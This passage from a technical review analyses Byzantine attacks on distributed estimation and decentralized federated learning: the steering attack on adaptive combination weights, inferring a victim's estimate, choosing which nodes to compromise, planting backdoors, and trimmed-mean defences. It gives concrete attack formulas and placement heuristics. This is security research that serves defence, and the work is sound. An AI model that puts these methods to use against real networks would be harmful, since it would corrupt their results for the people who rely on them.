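The weakness comes from the substitution in Zhao and Sayed's derivation. Their ideal rule measures each message's distance from the truth, but the practical rule measures its distance from the agent's current estimate. The difference hardly matters when neighbours are honest because, as Zhao and Sayed explain, learning has two stages. At first, neighbours' messages are too far from an agent's estimate to carry much weight, so the agent learns almost entirely from its own data. Two agents start to cooperate seriously only after those data have brought their estimates close together, which is good evidence that they share a target.

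A compromised node can skip the first stage, because it needs no data to send a value close to its victim's estimate. Zhao and Sayed also note that agents can't tell apart two targets that are too close together. The steering attacker imitates a neighbour whose target is slightly different from the victim's estimate, but too close for the victim to tell the difference. Each time the victim's estimate moves, the attacker moves the pretended target further along.

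The attack first appeared in a 2018 conference paper, *Resilient Distributed Diffusion for Multi-task Estimation*, and Li and colleagues analysed it further in their journal article. The attacker first works out the victim's previous estimate, $w_k(i-1)$. The victim never sends this estimate, but it does send an intermediate one, equal to the previous estimate plus a correction. An attacker that knows the victim's reading and step size can undo the correction. For example, in the one-dimensional LMS filter, an agent with an estimate of 8, a reading of 12 and a step size of 0.1 sends 8.4. The attacker subtracts $0.1\times12$ from 8.4 and divides the result by 0.9, which gives 8. In several dimensions, the attacker solves a small set of linear equations instead.

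This requirement is hard to meet because the compromised node must have the victim's reading and receive the victim's message before sending its own in the same round. An attacker with less knowledge has to estimate $w_k(i-1)$ from the messages it can intercept, and it captures fewer of its targets.

The simplest way to gain weight would be to send $w_k(i-1)$ back unchanged. The distance would be zero, so the weight would approach 1, but the victim would then replace its estimate with the same estimate every round. It would stop learning without going anywhere. The conference paper points this out as the reason why the attacker has to add something. What it adds is a small step towards the chosen state $w^c$:

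$$\psi_a(i)=w_k(i-1)+r\,[\,w^c-w_k(i-1)\,]$$

The attack step $r$ is a small positive number, 0.002 in the simulations. In the example, an attacker that wants to bring the agent's estimate to −4 sends $8+0.002\times(-12)=7.976$. This is 0.024 from the agent's previous estimate, while the agent's own message of 8.4 is 0.4 away. If those distances are typical, the attacker's weight is about 280 times the agent's self-weight, and the new estimate is about 7.978, slightly below the previous 8 even though the agent has just read 12.

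The attacker's message is also almost a copy, so it contains no evidence about the target. Zhao and Sayed's formula leaves out the correlations between the errors in different messages, so it treats the attacker's message as the most accurate one in the neighbourhood.

### Why the victim discounts its own data

In the two-dimensional simulation, the attacker's first message lies $0.002\times0.566=0.00113$ from the estimate of a settled victim, while the victim's own message is typically 0.0059 away. The squared ratio of these distances is 27, so once the running averages reflect them, the attacker has 27 times the victim's self-weight. If the victim has no other neighbours, the attacker has 96% of the total weight.

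The ratio then grows for two reasons. The attacker's step is proportional to the remaining gap, so its messages get closer to the victim's estimate as the victim approaches the chosen state. Meanwhile, the victim's own learning steps get longer. The further the estimate is from the true state, the worse it predicts the readings, and the larger the correction that each reading produces. With Gaussian measurement vectors in two dimensions, the average squared length of a learning step is

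$$\mu^2\,(4x^2+2\sigma^2),$$

where $x$ is the victim's distance from its true state. At $x=0$ this is the earlier 0.000035. At the chosen state it is 0.00016, almost five times as much.

So a victim under attack gives its own data less weight exactly when they show that something is wrong. When the victim is halfway to the attacker's chosen state, it gives the attacker about 110 times the weight it gives itself, even after allowing for the lag in the running averages. At 90% of the distance, the ratio is about 6,000. Li and colleagues prove that if the attacker's messages are always much closer to the victim's estimate than everyone else's, including the victim's own, the attacker's weight tends to 1 and all the others to 0.

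The loss of self-weight also explains why this attack, unlike one on fixed weights, needs no overshoot. As the victim nears the chosen state, the pull of its readings fades because its self-weight shrinks with the square of the remaining gap. The attacker's pull shrinks only in proportion to the gap, so it stays stronger until the victim arrives. The attacker can then hold the victim there by continuing to send the chosen state, although the same constant message would have moved a settled victim by only 1% at the start.

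A captured agent also looks healthy in that its estimate moves less randomly than an honest agent's, because it copies a message that contains no measurement noise. But its predictions fit its own readings poorly. Their average squared error is about 0.5 at the chosen state, compared with 0.175 at the true state. Li and colleagues base their own defence on errors of this kind.

The forgetting factor can delay the capture but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the compromised node used to work honestly on the other target, at (0.9, 0.9). The victim will have recorded a squared distance of 1.28 for it, and the node must send nearby messages for about 1,050 rounds before its weight even equals the victim's self-weight. A node that used to share the victim's target starts level with the honest neighbours and builds up its lead over a few hundred rounds. Li and colleagues note that the attack can start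 at any time, including after the network has settled on the right answer.

### How long the steering takes

Once the attacker has practically all the weight, the victim's new estimate equals the attacker's message. Subtracting $w^c$ from both sides of the attack formula gives

$$w_k(i)-w^c=(1-r)\,[\,w_k(i-1)-w^c\,].$$

Each round multiplies the gap by $1-r$, so after $i$ rounds a fraction $(1-r)^i$ of the original gap remains. Setting this equal to a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and taking logarithms gives Li and colleagues' convergence time:

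$$i=\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(1-r)}.$$

With $r=0.002$, the gap halves about every 350 rounds. After about 3,000 rounds, it is 0.25% of its original size, or 0.0014 in the units of the map. An honest agent that learns alone with $\mu=0.01$ halves its average error in about 70 rounds. The attack is five times slower than ordinary learning, which is partly why it works.

The formula gives a minimum time because it assumes that the attacker has full weight from the first round. Under that assumption, a larger $r$ makes the attack faster. However, the attacker's distance grows in proportion to $r$, so doubling $r$ divides its initial weight, relative to the victim's, by four.

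### How close is close enough?

Li and colleagues' proof requires that, in every round, the attacker's message be at a "much smaller" distance from the victim's estimate than every other message. At the published settings this holds only loosely, because the typical distances differ by a factor of about 5 and the lengths of honest learning steps vary a lot from round to round. If the measurement noise is Gaussian, then once the victim has settled, its own message is closer to its estimate than the attacker's message is in about 24% of rounds.

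Both papers acknowledge that chance can break the condition, and suggest that the attacker could stand still in those rounds by setting $r$ to zero. They found this unnecessary because the running average makes the weights robust to infrequent close messages. Their explanation seems right even though close messages are not infrequent, occurring in nearly a quarter of rounds. The running average covers roughly the last hundred squared distances, and the long learning steps dominate it.

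The condition is also stricter than necessary. At the published settings, the attacker's pull on a victim with no other neighbours is at least about 20 times the pull of the victim's own readings at every point on the route, and the attacker would still succeed with a much smaller advantage.

Honest neighbours are a more serious obstacle. Suppose $n$ of the victim's neighbours share its target, have settled there, and are not under attack themselves. Let $s$ be the typical distance of their messages from a settled victim, and let $b$ be the distance of the attacker's message. A message's pull is proportional to its weight times its distance, so the attacker's pull is proportional to $b/b^2=1/b$. When the victim has moved a distance $x$ from the true state, the squared distance of each honest message is about $s^2+x^2$, and together they pull it back with a strength proportional to

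$$\frac{n\,x}{s^2+x^2}.$$

This backward pull is greatest at $x=s$, where it equals $n/(2s)$. Beyond that point the honest neighbours lose weight faster than their distance grows, so they can no longer hold the victim. The attacker therefore breaks through if $1/b$ is greater than $n/(2s)$, which means that

$$n<\frac{2s}{b}.$$

With $s=0.0059$ and $b=0.00113$, the limit is about ten neighbours. A victim with twenty would stop less than 0.002 from its true state. The calculation is rough, since it ignores random fluctuations and small differences between the honest agents' estimates, but it implies that "much smaller" means the attacker has to be closer than the honest neighbours by a factor of more than half their number.

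An attacker that meets too much resistance can reduce $r$. Li and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and lowering it if the attack fails. The table applies the formulas to several attack steps, with the other settings unchanged.

| Attack step $r$ | Minimum rounds to close 99.75% of the gap | Attacker's initial weight relative to the victim's self-weight | Settled honest neighbours it can overcome |
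|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 12,000 | 440 | 41 |
| 0.001 | 6,000 | 109 | 20 |
| 0.002 | 3,000 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.005 | 1,200 | 4.4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 1.1 | 2 |

Honest neighbours therefore delay the attack in proportion to their number. They keep the victim safe only if the network's task ends before the attack does, or if the target moves in a way the attacker can't follow. The calculation also assumes that these neighbours stay at the true state. Any that the compromised node can reach directly may also be under attack, in which case they move with the victim instead of holding it back.

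### The attack in simulation

Li and colleagues tested the attack on their two-target network of 100 agents. The four compromised nodes all tried to bring their neighbours to (0.5, 0.5), with $r=0.002$ and $\nu=0.01$.

All the neighbours of the compromised nodes converged to (0.5, 0.5), whichever target they had started with. The average gap had almost disappeared by about round 3,000, as the convergence formula predicts. When the run ended at round 5,000, each victim gave almost no weight to any honest neighbour and kept a working link only to the compromised node. The mechanism that separates agents with different targets had cut the victims off from the agents that could have corrected them. The other honest agents found their own targets.

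Cooperation leaves a captured agent with a squared error of 0.32, roughly 180 times that of an agent that works alone (about 0.00175). In the simulation, the attack barely affected non-cooperative learning but raised the cooperative network's average error well above that of non-cooperative learning.

The result also fits the estimate of what honest neighbours can resist, though it doesn't test it. Every victim was captured, which suggests either that few had more than ten settled neighbours outside the attacker's reach or that the attack began before the agents had settled. An attacker that starts early probably meets less resistance, and the plotted runs show the attack from round 0, when honest estimates were still some way from their targets and honest learning steps were longer than 0.006.

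A second experiment used moving targets. Each true state travelled around a circle of radius 0.1 once every 2,000 rounds, and the chosen state did the same around (0.5, 0.5). The attack needs to change for this case because a victim closes only 0.2% of the gap per round. If the attacker aimed directly at the chosen state, the victim would trail behind it and travel a circle of about half the intended size.

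The attacker can correct for the chosen state's movement by aiming ahead of it. Let $\Delta$ be the distance and direction that the chosen state will move in the coming round. The attacker aims at the chosen state plus $\Delta/r$. The victim covers a fraction $r$ of the way to that point, so the extra term moves it by exactly $\Delta$, which matches the chosen state's movement. The gap between them is therefore multiplied by $1-r$ each round, as it is when the chosen state stays still.

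At the simulated speed, the attacker aims 0.157 ahead, which is more than the radius of the circle. The message stays close to the victim's estimate because it includes only a fraction $r$ of that lead. Even after convergence, the two remain about 0.0003 apart because the victim has to keep moving. The attacker's weight then levels off at about 99.9%, which is more than enough for the attack.

Both papers show this attack succeeding, but they describe its speed differently. The conference paper reports that the victims had converged to the moving state by round 500. With $r=0.002$, however, 37% of the original gap should remain at that point, even if the attacker has full weight. The journal article reports only that the victims gradually converge, which is easier to reconcile with the formula.

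### Strategic agents in models of opinion

Social scientists have studied a similar problem in models of how opinions spread. In a bounded-confidence model, each person averages all the opinions within a certain distance of their own, called the confidence radius. This is a cruder form of adaptive weighting, with equal weights inside the radius and zero outside it. *Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2015) adds a strategic agent that can state any opinion in each round and wants to bring as many others as possible into a target interval.

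Hegselmann and colleagues test a case with 11 voters whose opinions are spaced evenly from 0 to 1, a confidence radius of 0.15 and a target interval from 0.375 to 0.625. Three voters start inside the interval, and the best campaign they found brings in all 11 after ten rounds. They also prove that, with enough rounds, one strategic agent can always bring everyone in, provided neither the starting opinions nor the interval lie too close to the ends of the scale. For 11 voters and a radius of 0.15, their bound is about 155 rounds. As in plain consensus, the voters have no data of their own to pull their opinions back.

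The best tactics look quite different from the steering attack. In the early rounds of the optimal campaigns, the strategic agent placed its opinion exactly at the edge of some voter's confidence radius, as far away as it could go without being ignored. The weight is the same at any distance within the radius, so the pull on the voter grows with distance up to the edge and is zero beyond it.

Inverse-square weights have no cutoff, but the attacker's pull is still strongest at a particular distance. For a victim with no other neighbours, this is the distance of the victim's own message, where the attacker gets half the weight. In Li and colleagues' settings, that distance is 0.0059 at the start, and a message from there would move a settled victim by about 0.003 per round. Their attacker sends its first message from about a fifth of that distance and moves the victim by only 0.0011. This is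 nearly two thirds slower than possible, but it gives the attacker almost complete control because noise and honest neighbours then hardly affect the victim's route.

The sharp cut-off also makes the opinion problem sensitive to small errors. When Hegselmann and colleagues computed one campaign with ordinary rounded numbers, it seemed to win ten voters, but with exact fractions it won only four. Tiny rounding errors had put some opinions on the wrong side of a confidence radius. Inverse-square weights change smoothly, so a small error in the attacker's message reduces the message's weight only slightly.

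The best way to control voters is very hard to calculate. Even with 11 voters, the researchers couldn't establish the best possible result for campaigns of seven, eight or nine rounds. Much of the difficulty comes from having to influence everyone with one public statement per round, since an opinion that attracts one voter may move another the wrong way. A Byzantine node can send each neighbour a different message, so it can steer each one separately, which is much easier. It would lose that advantage over broadcast radio. A single message can't stay within 0.001 of both an agent near (0.1, 0.1) and another near (0.9, 0.9), so the node would have to choose which of them to steer first.

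## How much must the attacker know, and how far does its influence reach?

The steering attack needs the victim's previous estimate, which a strong attacker calculates from the victim's reading and step size. A real intruder may know neither, so Li and colleagues also simulated a weak attacker, which overhears the messages the victim sends and receives but has no access to the victim's data or settings. This attacker captured only a few of its neighbours.

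### Guessing the victim's estimate

The victim's previous estimate is a weighted average of the messages from the previous round. The attacker has heard those messages, so it lacks only the weights. It can infer them from the victim's next message, which is the estimate plus one small learning step. If the neighbourhood's only messages were 8 and 10 and the victim then sends 8.5, the weights were probably close to 75% and 25%.

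A single round is unreliable because the learning step distorts the result. The attacker therefore keeps a running guess $\hat a_{lk}$ of each weight and uses it to predict the victim's next message. The prediction error is

$$e(i)=\psi_k(i)-\sum_{l\in\mathcal N_k}\hat a_{lk}\,\psi_l(i-1),$$

and the attacker corrects each guess by a small amount, $\mu_A\,\psi_l(i-1)^{\mathsf T}e(i)$, with $\mu_A=0.002$ in the simulation. This is the same LMS method that the sensors use to find the leak. The attacker then sets any negative guesses to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1. Averaging the overheard messages with these weights gives an approximate estimate, which replaces the real one in the attack formula.

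Unlike the strong attack, the method also doesn't require the attacker to receive the victim's message before sending its own in the same round, because it uses messages from the previous round. But the attacker must still receive every message the victim receives, including those from agents that may be out of the compromised node's radio range.

To receive more weight than the victim gives itself, the attacker must guess the victim's previous estimate accurately enough that its message is closer to that estimate than the victim's own message is. In this simulation, the sensors were noisier than before, with a noise variance of about 0.8, and a settled victim's own message typically lay about 0.011 from its previous estimate. Messages from settled neighbours scatter over a similar distance, so an attacker that averages them with the wrong weights can easily lose its advantage. Wrong weights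 do little harm if the messages are almost identical.

The attacker was more likely to capture the agents for which its approximation was accurate throughout the run. Agents for which the approximation stayed poor gave the compromised node too little weight for the attack to work. Most of the targeted neighbours converged to their true states.

Even so, the network's mean-square deviation (MSD) was worse than under non-cooperative learning. A few captured agents are enough to cause this. The formula for agents working alone gives an MSD of about 0.008 at this noise level, while a captured agent has a squared error of about 0.32. Capturing three of the 96 honest agents would raise the network average to 0.01 even if the others had no error. The average therefore shows that a weak attacker can seriously damage a few agents, but not that it can control a network.

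### Can a captured agent pass the attack on?

A captured agent still sends messages to its other neighbours, which now carry the attacker's chosen state. Li and colleagues argue that adaptive weights stop the attack from spreading past the captured agent. They state in a lemma that an attacker cannot change the final state of any agent that isn't its immediate neighbour.

The proof considers a compromised node linked to a large group of honest agents, who are all linked to each other. Another honest agent, $l$, is linked to everyone in the group but not to the compromised node. The attacker has captured the whole group. Suppose $l$ has also settled at a wrong state. Its estimate stays there only if the group's pull on $l$ exactly cancels the effect of the new learning steps.

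The weights change slowly, so the proof treats the group's pull on $l$ as constant. The learning steps are random, and a constant can equal a random quantity only if both are zero. The pull is zero only if $l$ has reached the group's state or gives the group no weight. The first case is impossible because $l$'s own data would keep producing corrections at that state. So $l$ gives the group no weight, learns alone, and reaches its true state.

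The problem with this proof is that it requires $l$'s estimate to stop moving. With a constant step size, every agent's estimate keeps moving, even without an attacker. The proof allows random learning steps at the true state because they average zero. By the same standard, $l$ could stay near a wrong state if the group's pull and $l$'s learning steps cancelled on average.

They can. *Diffusion LMS over Multitask Networks* proves that when weights are constant and neighbours aim at different states, the average estimates settle with a lasting bias, which can be large if the states are far apart. If $l$ gives a small total weight $A$ to captured neighbours and they are a distance $D$ from its true state, its average estimate shifts by about

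$$\frac{A}{A+\mu}\,D.$$

This is the earlier formula for a constant message, simplified for small weights. The published pictures of the network after the attack omit a link once both of its weights fall below 0.01. The step size is also 0.01, so by this formula an omitted link with a weight just below the cut-off could still move an agent almost halfway to the chosen state.

Adaptive weights usually fall much lower. If $l$'s true state is (0.1, 0.1) and its only neighbour is captured and held at (0.5, 0.5), that neighbour acts like a stubborn node and shifts $l$ by only 0.006, or 1% of the distance. A lone agent's random error of 0.04 would hide this shift, but the shift is larger than the 0.004 error that a hundred cooperating agents could ideally achieve, and it doesn't average out over time.

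The shift grows with the number of captured neighbours. With ten of them and no honest neighbours, the same calculation gives a shift of 0.076, or 13% of the distance. With more than 14, it gives no resting point near the true state. The combined pull brings $l$ closer to the group, which increases the group's weight, and $l$ continues to the chosen state. The lemma's conclusion is therefore least secure for the large group it describes.

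The timing of the attack may matter even more. If it starts after the network has settled, the captured neighbours' estimates begin next to $l$'s and move away by about 0.001 per round. This drift is much smaller than the usual scatter of their messages, about 0.006, so it should not make $l$ lower their weights. $l$ keeps averaging with them and moves along too. With five captured neighbours and no others, $l$ gives them a total weight of about five sixths, and the formula puts it about 99% of the way to the chosen state. Honest neighbours that stay at the true state would counteract this pull, and an agent with more honest neighbours than captured ones should not follow the captured ones.

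In the simulation by Li and colleagues, every agent outside the compromised nodes' neighbourhoods reached its own target. But the plotted attack began in round 0, before any estimates had settled, and those agents probably had honest neighbours whose messages counteracted the attack. The calculations here use averages and ignore random fluctuations, so they don't prove that a capture would spread. They do give good reason to doubt that two steps is a general limit.

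### Capturing the whole network

If the attack reaches only immediate neighbours, an attacker must compromise at least one neighbour of every honest agent to capture them all. The compromised agents then form what graph theory calls a dominating set, meaning that every agent outside the set has a neighbour inside it.

One compromised neighbour per victim is enough. Li and colleagues prove that several compromised nodes sending a victim the same steering message have the same effect as one, because they share the weight that one would have received.

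Suppose six agents, numbered 1 to 6, are arranged in a row, and each can reach only the agents next to it. Agents 2 and 5 form a dominating set, because 2 reaches 1 and 3 while 5 reaches 4 and 6. One agent wouldn't be enough, since no agent has more than two neighbours.

An obvious way to find such a set is to keep picking the node that covers the most uncovered agents, counting itself. In the row of six, nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5 tie for the first choice because each covers three agents. If the attacker picks 3, no single node covers the remaining agents 1, 5 and 6, so the attacker ends up with three nodes instead of two.

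Checking every possible set avoids this mistake but soon becomes impractical. If no agent has more than nine neighbours, an attacker must compromise at least ten nodes to reach a whole network of 100, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten nodes from 100. Finding the smallest dominating set is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. This difficulty gives the defender little protection. As Li and colleagues note, the simple method works well in practice, and an attacker can usually compromise a few extra nodes.

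The paper concludes that a dominating set is both necessary and sufficient. It is sufficient only if the attacker captures every neighbour it targets, which the weak attacker didn't. Whether it is necessary depends on the two-step argument. If captured agents can bring others under the attacker's influence, fewer compromised nodes may be enough.

### Influence along paths

An attacker's influence reaches further when the weights are fixed. Ying and Sayed (2014), in *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, study diffusion networks in which some groups of agents send messages to others but take in nothing from them. They give malicious agents as one example of a sending group. Every agent in both the sending and receiving groups keeps learning from new data.

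They prove that when the step sizes are small enough, the senders alone determine where the receivers settle, whatever the receivers' own data indicate. Let $T_{SR}$ hold the weights that receivers give to senders, and $T_{RR}$ the weights that receivers give to themselves and each other. The senders' shares in the receivers' final estimates are

$$T_{SR}+T_{SR}T_{RR}+T_{SR}T_{RR}^2+\dots$$

The first term is the senders' direct influence, the second is what the receivers pass on after one more step, and so on. For each receiver, the senders' shares add up to 1, which leaves no share for its own data.

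Suppose two honest agents stand in a line between two stubborn nodes, one fixed at 0 on the left and one at 10 on the right. Each honest agent repeatedly averages its own value with those of its two neighbours, giving each a weight of one third. The left honest agent never receives messages directly from the node at 10, but that node still influences it through the right one. This influence is zero in the first step, and later steps add 1/9, 2/27, 4/81 and so on, for a total of one third. The two honest agents therefore settle near 3.3 and 6.7.

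The influence of a single message fades with distance. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, estimate how one batch of training data affects the other agents in a network that trains a model together. They find that the batch's influence along any path is a product that includes the weight of every link on that path, so it shrinks exponentially with the number of hops. With weights of one third, a message has a ninth of its original strength after two hops and a twenty-seventh after three. A compromised node can make up for this by sending a false message every round, because the small amounts that arrive accumulate.

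Ying and Sayed recommend adaptive weights as one protection against this kind of control, but those are the weights that the steering attack exploits.

### Choosing which nodes to compromise

When influence spreads along paths, its strength depends on where it starts. In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have studied the choice of starting points extensively for computer viruses, epidemics and misinformation on social networks, but hardly at all for decentralized federated learning. There, agents train a machine-learning model together by averaging its parameters with their neighbours', without sharing their training data.

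Piaseczny and colleagues compare two ways to place attackers. One chooses the most central nodes, those with well-connected neighbours. The other, MaxSpAN-FL, spreads the attackers out. It builds a region around each node, from the nearest nodes outward, and picks attackers whose regions overlap as little as possible. Central nodes are often close together, so their influence overlaps. In the simulations, choosing central nodes worked well in small networks but less well as the networks grew. A hybrid that starts with spread-out attackers and moves some of them according to the network's structure did the most damage in most of the networks tested.

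Both approaches rely on rules of thumb about the shape of the network. In September 2026, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, proposed an index based on the averaging itself. If $W$ is the matrix of fixed weights, the entry of $W^t$ for agents $i$ and $k$ gives the total weight that passes from $k$ to $i$ in exactly $t$ steps. Their Byzantine Placement Influence (BPI) adds up these entries over $T$ rounds, from every Byzantine node to every honest one, and divides by the number of honest agents:

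$$\Phi_T=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\sum_{k\in\mathcal B}\,[W^t]_{ik}.$$

$\mathcal H$ is the set of honest agents and $\mathcal B$ is the set of Byzantine agents. In the row of three sensors with Metropolis weights, a compromised middle sensor scores one third per round, or 0.67 after two rounds. A compromised end sensor scores only 0.39 over the same two rounds, because its messages take longer to reach the far end. Its score per round then rises towards one third, so in the long run its total is 0.5 below the middle sensor's, a gap of one and a half rounds. A good position gives the attacker an early advantage, which matters most when the network is large and training is short.

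To calculate the index, an attacker needs to know the links and weights but none of the agents' data. With Metropolis weights, which depend only on the links, a map of the network is enough. Testing every placement would take too long in large networks, so Gabrielli and Tolomei use two shortcuts. Greedy-BPI adds one node at a time, choosing the one that raises the index most. Swap-BPI then exchanges chosen nodes for others until no single exchange raises the index.

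They tested these placements on networks of 50 agents, five of them Byzantine, which learned to recognise handwritten digits over 30 rounds. The networks used six types of graph, with similar numbers of links but different structures. In one attack, the Byzantine nodes added the same large error to their models every round. In the other, they planted a backdoor by training on images with a small white square, all labelled 0, so that honest agents would learn to read any digit with that square as a 0. The table gives averages over five runs.

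| Type of graph | Accuracy lost (points): random | Accuracy lost: most links | Accuracy lost: MaxSpAN-FL | Accuracy lost: Swap-BPI | Backdoor success: random | Backdoor success: Swap-BPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of small, fully linked groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (groups with more links between them) | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (a few large hubs) | 14.1 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 59.5% |
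| Loosely linked communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 64.7% |
| Dense core with a sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 60.6% |
| Random points linked by distance | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 48.9% |

In the first two graphs, most nodes are in similar positions, so careful placement gains little. In the graph with a dense core, careful placement more than triples the success of the backdoor. Choosing the nodes with the most links works well in graphs with hubs, but hardly better than choosing at random in the graph based on distance, where spreading the attackers out does better. One of the two BPI methods caused the largest loss of accuracy on every graph and planted the most successful backdoor on five of the six. The exception was the dragonfly graph, where MaxSpAN-FL did better with 46.0%, but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

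The backdoor also spread to honest agents with no Byzantine neighbour. But in a separate test on a ring, it died out after a few hops, probably because honest agents kept training on clean data.

### Weight matters more than numbers

The index counts some compromised nodes more than others, which fits He and colleagues' argument that harm depends on the total weight of an agent's compromised neighbours. If their messages are equally false, one compromised neighbour with a weight of 0.5 moves the agent more than three times as far as three with weights of 0.05 each do together.

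The weights also explain why a node's number of links is an unreliable guide to its influence. Under the Metropolis rule, a hub with nine less-connected neighbours gets a weight of 0.1 from each, or 0.9 in total. A node with two neighbours, neither of which has more links, gets one third from each, or 0.67 in total. The hub has more than four times as many links but only 35% more immediate influence. Any weight that two compromised nodes give each other is also wasted, because the attacker already controls both.

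With adaptive weights, the number of compromised nodes is an even poorer guide to the harm they can do. One steering node can obtain nearly all of a victim's weight, and nine more that send the same message would add nothing. BPI can't predict this, because it assumes fixed weights and the steering attacker's weight depends on what it sends. Counting compromised neighbours would miss the danger whether weights are fixed or adaptive. The total weight on those neighbours and how well the honest agents are connected also set formal limits on what any defence can achieve.

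The placement of Byzantine nodes can decide whether a defence appears to work. Gabrielli and Tolomei repeated an evaluation of BALANCE, a defence in which each agent ignores models that differ too much from its own. The networks had 20 agents, four of them Byzantine. With the Byzantine nodes in their original positions, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring. With four different nodes chosen by Swap-BPI, the success rates rose to 99.8% and 82.4%. In some cases, the backdoor was more successful against BALANCE than against plain averaging. They attribute this to the filter giving more influence to malicious models that stay within its threshold.

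## Does discarding outlying messages stop the steering?

BALANCE filters messages by distance. An older kind of filter ranks the values each agent receives and drops the most extreme, however close they are to the agent's own. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) shows that this keeps honest agents within the range of their own starting values. The attacker can still choose where in that range they settle. In a multi-task network, the range is wide enough to include the state the steering attack led its victims to.

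### Dropping the extremes

The designer assumes that no agent has more than $F$ compromised neighbours. In each round, an agent drops the $F$ largest of its neighbours' values that are above its own and the $F$ smallest that are below it. If fewer than $F$ values lie on one side, it drops all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

Suppose $F=1$ and an agent that holds 10 receives 9, 11 and 12 from honest neighbours and 28 from a compromised one. It drops 9 and 28 and moves to 11, the average of 10, 11 and 12. Without the filter it would have moved to 14. If the compromised neighbour sends 11.5 instead of 28, the agent drops 9 and 12 and moves to about 10.8. The filter keeps the false value only because it lies between two honest ones.

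An agent's new value stays within the range of honest values on any graph, as long as at most $F$ of the values it receives are compromised. If the agent keeps a compromised value higher than its own, it must have dropped $F$ values at least as high. At most $F-1$ of those can be compromised, so at least one is honest, and the compromised value lies between that honest value and the agent's own. The same argument works for low values.

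In the earlier network of three agents, the honest two hold 0 and 2 while the compromised node always sends 10. With the filter, the agent at 2 drops both of the other values and stays at 2. The agent at 0 drops the 10, keeps the 2, and moves halfway towards it each round. Both end up at 2 instead of 10. But an attacker can still bring them to 1.3 by sending 1.3 every round. The agent that starts at 0 then drops the other honest agent's value, as does the agent that starts at 2, and each moves halfway to 1.3 every round. The attacker can bring them to any value from 0 to 2 by constantly sending that value.

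LeBlanc and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated network of 14 nodes whose best-connected node was compromised. With plain averaging, the compromised node drove the others outside their starting range of 0 to 1. With the filter, the others agreed on a value inside that range, but the researchers acknowledge that the attacker could have picked any value within it. Their definition of resilience allows this.

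A Byzantine node can also prevent the three agents from agreeing. If it sends 10 to the agent at 2 and −10 to the agent at 0, both agents drop everything they receive, so neither ever moves.

### Why connectivity is not enough

The filter can also prevent agreement when every agent is honest. In the row of three sensors with readings of 9, 10 and 14, no reading changes if $F=1$, because each end sensor discards its only neighbour's message and the middle one discards the messages from both of its neighbours.

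More links don't necessarily solve this. The usual measure of how well a graph holds together is its connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal splits it. If agents know the whole graph and can relay messages along separate paths, a connectivity of $2F+1$ is enough for them to agree despite $F$ compromised nodes that broadcast. LeBlanc and colleagues construct a graph of eight nodes with a connectivity of 5, which should be enough for $F=2$. The nodes form two groups of four, and each is linked to every other node in its group and to two nodes in the other group. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, every node receives exactly two values from the other group and drops both, so the groups never agree. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram, 2022) describes a more extreme case, in which two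 fully linked halves have one link per node between them. With 100 nodes the connectivity is 50, yet the filter can fail even at $F=1$.

Both graphs have many links between the groups, but no single node has enough of them. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore define a different property, $r$-robustness. A set of nodes is $r$-reachable if at least one node in it has $r$ or more neighbours outside the set. A graph is $r$-robust if, in every pair of non-empty sets with no node in common, at least one set is $r$-reachable. The eight-node graph isn't 3-robust, because no node in either group has three neighbours outside its group.

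They prove that the filter brings the honest agents to agreement if the graph is $(2F+1)$-robust. The number comes from comparing the agents with the highest values to those with the lowest. For the gap to close, an honest agent in one of these sets has to use an honest value from outside its set. It may drop $F$ of the outside values, and another $F$ may be compromised, so it needs $2F+1$ outside neighbours to be sure that one honest value remains. Another of their constructed graphs shows that a robustness of $2F$ is not always enough.

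Every agent in a robust network needs at least $2F+1$ neighbours, and no network of $n$ agents can be more than $\lceil n/2\rceil$-robust (half of $n$, rounded up). This rule can therefore guarantee agreement among 20 agents only up to $F=4$, even if they are all linked to each other. Testing an existing network for robustness is slow. LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient method, and a network of 20 agents has about 1.7 billion pairs of sets to check. Building a robust network is easier, because a designer can start with a small robust one and link each new agent to at least $2F+1$ existing members. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) gives methods for reaching the maximum robustness with as few links as possible.

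### When the agents have their own costs

Sundaram and Gharesifard add the filter to their method for agents with private cost functions, so each agent discards extreme values before averaging. Their guarantee requires a $(2F+1)$-robust network and step sizes that shrink to zero but add up to infinity. The honest agents then come to agree and end up between the lowest and highest of their own minimisers, the points where their individual costs are smallest.

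The honest agents can't stay outside the range of their minimisers. If they have nearly agreed on a value above that range, the slope of each honest agent's function moves its value back down, and no message that passes the filter can raise the highest honest value any further.

Between the honest agents' minimisers, the slopes of their costs point in different directions, which an attacker can exploit. For example, if each of three agents has a cost equal to the squared distance from its reading, and the two honest agents have readings of 0 and 2, their joint optimum is 1. A compromised third agent that always sends 1.3 brings both of them to 1.3, even when outlying messages are discarded.

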